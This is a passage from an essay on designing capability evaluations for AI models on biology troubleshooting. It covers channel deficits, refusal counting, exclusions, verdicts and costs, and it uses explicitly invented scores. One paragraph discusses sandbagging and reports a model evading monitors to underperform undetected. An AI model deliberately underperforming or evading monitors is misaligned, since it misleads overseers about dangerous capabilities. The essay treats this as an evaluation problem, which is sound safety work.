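| Free | "The water was hot enough to kill the yeast. Start at about 35 °C." |
| Multiple choice | The letter for "The water was too hot", among four options that include "The water was too cold" |
| Structured | Two named fields, one containing step 2 and the other "lower the temperature" |

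That makes twelve combinations, or cells. The model should have the same room to reason in each cell, so that only the final answer has to follow the format. Every cell can use the same items, since the model carries no memory from one run to the next.

The marking needs to be tested separately. The prompt in Reflection AI's testing software included an instruction to put the chosen letters after the word "ANSWER", with a placeholder that began with a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the software treated their clear answers as missing until Reflection AI changed it to remove the sign before marking.

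### Easy questions and copies of the item

Easy control items show whether a channel works at all. The simplest ones ask about a main item but require no troubleshooting, such as "How hot was the water in step 2?" They use the same page or recording and the same answer form as the real question.

A model can score well on a control task and still have a serious deficit. If it reads each detail correctly 85% of the time and a diagnosis depends on five details, it will read all five correctly only 44% of the time (0.85^5), assuming independent errors.

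The battery therefore includes extra runs in which the model copies out the item before answering it in the same response. The evaluator marks the answer twice, once against the true item and once against the model's copy, as Cohen and Dehaene did with misread sums. For the yeast item, "too cold" would be the right answer to a copy that gives 16 °C.

Copying may change the result simply because the model writes more before it answers, so the evaluator should also have it copy the text version. If copying raises the text score as much as the image score, better reading of the image does not explain the gain. Li and Shi found that transcribing and reviewing in one response often went badly, but their recordings lasted 26 to 85 minutes. Copying a short procedure should leave plenty of room for the answer.

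### Which runs to set aside

The first exclusion step is to check which model answered. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes "fallbacks", in which the system switches to a less capable model after a biology question. An update cut these by about 85%, but even a question about yeast might trigger one. The evaluator should record which model produced each reply and discard any that did not come from the model being tested.

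The next possible cause of failure is refusal, which can hide a great deal of ability. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the version of the model intended for release refused outright on a task about evading DNA suppliers' checks, while a version without trained refusals set a new record. Evaluators should use such a version if the developer will provide one.

If they can't, the way they count refusals may decide the verdict. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge, with 80% as the threshold for concern. The reported scores correspond to these results, if the model refused only the 16 questions that separate them:

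| Treatment of refusals | Score |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 38 of 60 (63%) |
| Leave out | 38 of 44 (86%) |
| Count as successes | 54 of 60 (90%) |

Leaving refusals out is reasonable when there are few, but when there are many, the remaining questions may be unusually easy. On a SecureBio test about human pathogens, Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 when refusals were left out, but Opus 4 had refused more than 90% of the questions. SecureBio flags results on its charts when a model refuses over a quarter of a test, and the battery could use the same limit. A cell that loses more than a quarter of its runs to refusals would count as untested, unless its score passes the threshold even with those runs counted as failures.

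The evaluator should read a refusal in full before setting it aside, because the reply may still contain the right answer, which would show the ability. GPT-5.5 began every run of one protein-design task with a refusal but often went on to meet many of the criteria for success.

Evaluators should separate faults in their own software from errors in the model's output. They should repeat a run if a server crashes or an image fails to load, but count it if the model writes an invalid answer, because output failures are one of the things the battery measures. For example, SecureBio saw GPT-5.5 reason well about biology and then make indentation errors when submitting a Python script, and those errors belong in the structured-answer score.

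Finally, some runs reach the token limit before the model answers. Reflection AI allowed up to 65,536 tokens per call and gave no credit for such replies. In a matched battery, the evaluator should repeat these runs with a larger limit and report how many there were in each cell, since one form may need more tokens than another.

### Scores for three invented models

All the scores in the next table are invented. They are based on 150 items and exclude the runs described above, and the multiple-choice scores are corrected for guessing. Scores on the easy controls are in brackets. The evaluator decided beforehand that 50% on the main items would count as having the ability.

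| Model | Item presented as | Free answer | Multiple choice | Structured answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Text | 72% (99%) | 75% (99%) | 70% (97%) |
| A | Image | 33% (85%) | 34% (86%) | 32% (83%) |
| A | Speech | 66% (98%) | 69% (98%) | 64% (95%) |
| A | All three | 65% (97%) | 67% (98%) | 63% (94%) |
| B | Text | 71% (99%) | 73% (99%) | 22% (31%) |
| B | Image | 69% (99%) | 71% (99%) | 21% (30%) |
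| B | Speech | 68% (98%) | 70% (98%) | 21% (30%) |
| B | All three | 70% (99%) | 72% (99%) | 22% (31%) |
| C | Text | 11% (99%) | 14% (99%) | 11% (97%) |
| C | Image | 11% (98%) | 14% (98%) | 10% (96%) |
| C | Speech | 2% (38%) | 4% (40%) | 2% (37%) |
| C | All three | 11% (98%) | 14% (98%) | 10% (96%) |

Model A solves 72% of the items when they are presented as text, so it can troubleshoot. It solves only about a third when they are presented as images, whatever format it answers in, which points to an input deficit. With 150 items in both forms, chance could not plausibly produce a 39-point gap.

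The copies show that Model A scores lower with images because it misreads them. In 150 runs with images, it copies every important detail correctly in 67 and solves 49 of those. In the other 83 it gets an important detail wrong, but in 61 of them its answer is right for the procedure it wrote down. Its answer is therefore correct for the item as copied in 110 of 150 runs, or 73%, almost the same as its score with text. If it had copied nearly all the images correctly and still failed, the evaluator would instead check whether images made it reason less.

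Model B has an output deficit. It does well in all four input forms when it can write freely or choose a letter, but scores about 22% when it has to fill in named fields. Its score on the easy controls also falls to about 30% with named fields, so the difficulty of the troubleshooting is not the cause. Of its 150 structured answers to text items, 45 are in valid form, and 33 of those are right (73%). The other 105 are in invalid form, but an evaluator who reads them finds the right answer in 76 (72%). Since accuracy is about the same in both groups, the broken format is not a sign of bad reasoning here.

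Model C fails the main items in every form. Its control scores are nearly perfect for text and images, so it can take in the procedures and express an answer. But it fails most of the speech controls, so its 2% on spoken items is no evidence about troubleshooting.

### Four verdicts

The evaluator can now give each form a verdict.

| Verdict | When it applies | Invented examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ability shown | The score passes the threshold, and neither guessing nor leaked answers explain it | Model A with text and speech; Model B with free answers and multiple choice |
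| Ability masked | The score is below the threshold, but the model solves the same items in another form or correctly solves the items as it misread them | Model A with images; Model B with structured answers |
| Not shown | The score is below the threshold in every form that passes its controls | Model C with text and images |
| Untested | The controls fail, too many runs are missing, or nobody ran the test | Model C with speech |

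A developer could not cite Model A's 33% on images as a reason to release it without safeguards, because the model has shown the ability with text. Beam has not been tested on the 172 image questions in the VCT, which is different from failing them.

Saying that an ability was "not shown" is a weaker claim than saying it is "absent". Model C scored 11% on text, so its true rate on items like these is unlikely to be above about 17%, but that limit applies only to the settings used in the test. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a claim about a model's capability that leaves out the settings is really a claim about one test configuration.

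Model C might also be underperforming on purpose. Its uncorrected multiple-choice score is about 36%, above the 25% expected from guessing, so it shows no sign of recognising the right answers and avoiding them, but that check is easy to evade. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model was able to underperform in evaluations without detection. A model may also have less reason to hide its ability with yeast than with viruses, which is another reason to repeat a sample with restricted questions.

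### Whether one good format is enough

A critic could say that most of this work is unnecessary. To find out whether a model is dangerous, the evaluator could test it only in its best form. A high score would show that it is dangerous, and a low one would support a rule-out claim.

This is right once the evaluator knows which form is best. Text is a sensible first guess, but Claude Opus 4.7 added up facts more accurately from an image than from text, and Pixtral-12B solved far more arithmetic problems from its own copies than from the originals. The best answer form can vary too. Testing Model B with structured answers alone would have led to a false rule-out claim, even with perfect text items.

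The evaluator can avoid this error without all twelve cells. A few comparisons can find a good form, and controls can show that it works. The remaining cells mainly help explain a failure and judge how easily someone could repair it.

### The highest of many scores

Choosing the best of twelve scores creates a different problem, because the highest score is partly the luckiest. Suppose a model's true success rate is 15% in every cell, the danger threshold is 20%, and each cell has 60 items. The standard deviation of a score is

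√(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 60) = 4.6 percentage points.

The largest of twelve independent scores will be 22.5% on average, about 1.63 standard deviations above the true rate. The evaluator would then usually place a model above the threshold when it belongs below. Using the same items in every cell should reduce this overestimate, because the scores will tend to rise and fall together.

The evaluator can avoid most of this inflation by using half the items to choose the best form and the other half to measure the model's score in that form. If even the highest of the twelve scores is below the threshold, no correction is needed, because the inflation makes the rule-out claim safer.

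The evaluator must not credit an item whenever the model gets it right in any cell. With four input forms and three runs of each, a model that guesses among four options has twelve chances at each question and would get it right at least once 97% of the time (1 − 0.75^12).

### When a channel deficit limits real use

Some people may object that a deficit on one form of the test is a real limitation. If Model A misreads pages, it will give poor advice to a user who photographs a laboratory notebook, and calling the ability "masked" could exaggerate the danger.

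That objection has force for a product whose developer controls every input and output, but it is much weaker if users can add their own software. A separate program could transcribe the page and give Model A the text, which would remove most of the model's deficit. Li and Shi tested a similar setup, in which models that could not accept sound worked from another model's transcripts of the recordings. These models wrote reviews with better coverage and fewer unsupported claims than a model working directly from the sound. Anyone can build such a system around Beam, since Reflection AI has published its weights.

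Model B's deficit is even less of a barrier here. A person asking why an experiment failed would read an ordinary written answer and wouldn't need named fields. The deficit could matter more for an agent that has to control laboratory equipment, at least until somebody writes a program to convert its answers.

Transcription won't always make up for a channel deficit. A program that describes a photograph may leave out the one detail an expert would notice, and the added step may be too slow for some tasks. An evaluator who wants to count the deficit as protection should therefore add the missing transcriber or converter and test the model again. If the score recovers, the deficit is protective only as long as nobody else adds such a tool.

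### What the battery costs

The full design needs 7,830 runs for each model.

| Part | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Main items | 150 items × 12 cells × 3 runs | 5,400 |
| Easy controls | 30 items × 12 cells × 3 runs | 1,080 |
| Copy the item, then answer freely | 150 items × 3 input forms × 3 runs | 1,350 |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If each run uses 1,500 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, a run costs about 21 cents and the whole battery about $1,660. Marking the free answers costs extra. For another biology test, Reflection AI had three models vote on whether each free answer was correct. An evaluator who uses this method should also check a sample by hand.

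Writing the items would cost far more. If each item takes three hours to write and review at $100 an hour, 150 items cost $45,000, though the evaluator can reuse them for many models. Leaving out cells therefore saves little when the questions are short.

The calculation changes for long tasks. At $10 a run, roughly what the AI Security Institute paid for its longest hacking attempts, the full design would cost about $78,000 per model. A reduced design starts with text items and free answers, and then changes one thing at a time:

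| | Free answer | Multiple choice | Structured answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Image | Yes | – | Yes |
| Speech | Yes | – | – |

With 60 items and two runs per cell, this takes 720 runs. Fifteen controls add 180, and one copying run per item for images and speech adds 120. The total is 1,020 runs, or 13% of the full design. This costs about $220 for short questions or $10,200 for long tasks.

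The evaluator can use the cell for images with structured answers to check whether the two changes act independently, as with the diagonals in the crossed table for patients. If they do, Model A's score should be 0.33 × 0.70 ÷ 0.72 = 32%, based on the other three cells, which matches the invented table. If the real score is much lower than predicted, the evaluator should fill in the missing cells.

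The smaller design would easily detect the deficits of Models A and B, but it would miss slight ones. If a model's results differ between two forms on 12% of the items, then with 60 items and one run of each, the gap between its scores on the two forms is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way. The evaluator should therefore move to the full design when a score is within about 10 points of the danger threshold. A model that clearly passes the threshold in the first cell, on unseen items and without cheating, has shown the ability, so the evaluator can stop there.
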